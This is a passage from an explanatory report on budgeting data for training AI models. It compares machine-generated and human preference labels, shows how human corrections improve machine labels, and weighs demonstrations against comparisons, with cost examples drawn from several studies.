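Replacing 20% of the machine labels with true ones closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a model trained entirely on machine labels and one trained entirely on true labels. No annotators took part, because the "people" were written profiles with synthetic preferences. A developer with access to the three stronger models could also have them label the other 80%, which might close part of the gap before the developer hires anyone.

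Similar methods work for simpler kinds of label. In Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), *ACT as Human*, one model labelled pictures and short texts, another estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and people reviewed the labels rated most likely to be wrong. This saved up to 90% of the cost of human annotation. On most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2 percentage points of those trained on human labels alone.

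### Why both findings can be true

Human labels did badly in the fixed-budget study, where they replaced machine labels, and well in the other projects, where they corrected existing ones. Suppose a developer has 100,000 machine-labeled comparisons, 80% of them labeled correctly, and $13,000 for 10,000 human labels that are always correct. If annotators relabel random comparisons, they fix 2,000 mistakes and raise label accuracy to 82%. If the developer can find comparisons that the machine gets wrong half the time, annotators fix 5,000 mistakes and raise accuracy to 85%.

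The human labels can then improve the remaining machine labels. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, accuracy rose by 15 points after annotators corrected 6% of the labels. Those corrections alone can't explain the increase, so much of the gain must have come from the reward model applying them to similar pairs, and from leaving out doubtful machine labels. In the Skywork project, human-checked examples also guided the labelling of pairs that no annotator saw. Banerjee and colleagues only pooled the two kinds of data, so their human comparisons didn't affect the machine ones.

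In the projects that successfully combined human and machine preference data, people and machines also judged the same kinds of answers. In the fixed-budget study, the answers came from different sources, and a model trained on the mixture had to learn two styles at once.

Once another $1,000 of machine labels brings no improvement, a developer has reason to spend the money on human corrections instead, since doing so sacrifices no quality. Banerjee and colleagues recommend starting with machine data, but leave open whether a small amount of well-chosen human data would improve results beyond the point where machine data levels off. The other experiments suggest that it would, but none compared the options at equal cost.

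### Written answers or comparisons

A developer who hires people must also decide whether to have them compare two answers or write a good one for the model to imitate, called a demonstration. Raghavendra and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs to test how to divide a budget between comparisons and demonstrations. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school mathematics, with between 100 and 20,000 examples each.

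With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best mixtures contained a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics. An untrained model often answers a word problem with a bare number, and DPO penalizes it for moving far from its starting behaviour, so it is slow to learn to write out steps. When Raghavendra and colleagues used just 1,000 of 10,000 examples as demonstrations, the model learned the format, and the comparisons that followed were much more useful.

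Raghavendra and colleagues took prices for human annotation from earlier work, at 50 cents to $1.00 for a demonstration and 67 cents for a comparison. At the higher price for demonstrations, a developer with $10,000 could spend $1,000 on 1,000 demonstrations and the rest on about 13,400 comparisons. With only $500, it would be better to buy 500 demonstrations and no comparisons. They also tried other prices, with a demonstration costing anywhere from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. Under most of these prices, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest on comparisons.

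This helps explain why human data did so little at small budgets in the fixed-budget study. Every human budget up to $1,000 bought fewer than 800 comparisons, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations alone work better in that range. Banerjee and colleagues did use the preferred answers as demonstrations, but these were whatever answers the datasets contained. They didn't test paying people to write good demonstrations, though $1,000 would have bought 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

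In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the related question of how to divide a budget between correct labels and comparisons of AI outputs. Their method learns the division from the data, and they prove that its estimates are as precise as possible once the dataset is large enough. The proof is about estimating statistical quantities, so it doesn't show how to train a chatbot.

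The prices in Raghavendra and colleagues' study also come from fairly easy tasks. Writing a legal brief can take a lawyer days, while comparing two briefs may take an hour, so a demonstration could cost far more than ten times as much as a comparison. A developer would still need some demonstrations if the model couldn't yet produce a brief worth comparing. All the models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and on mathematics the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.
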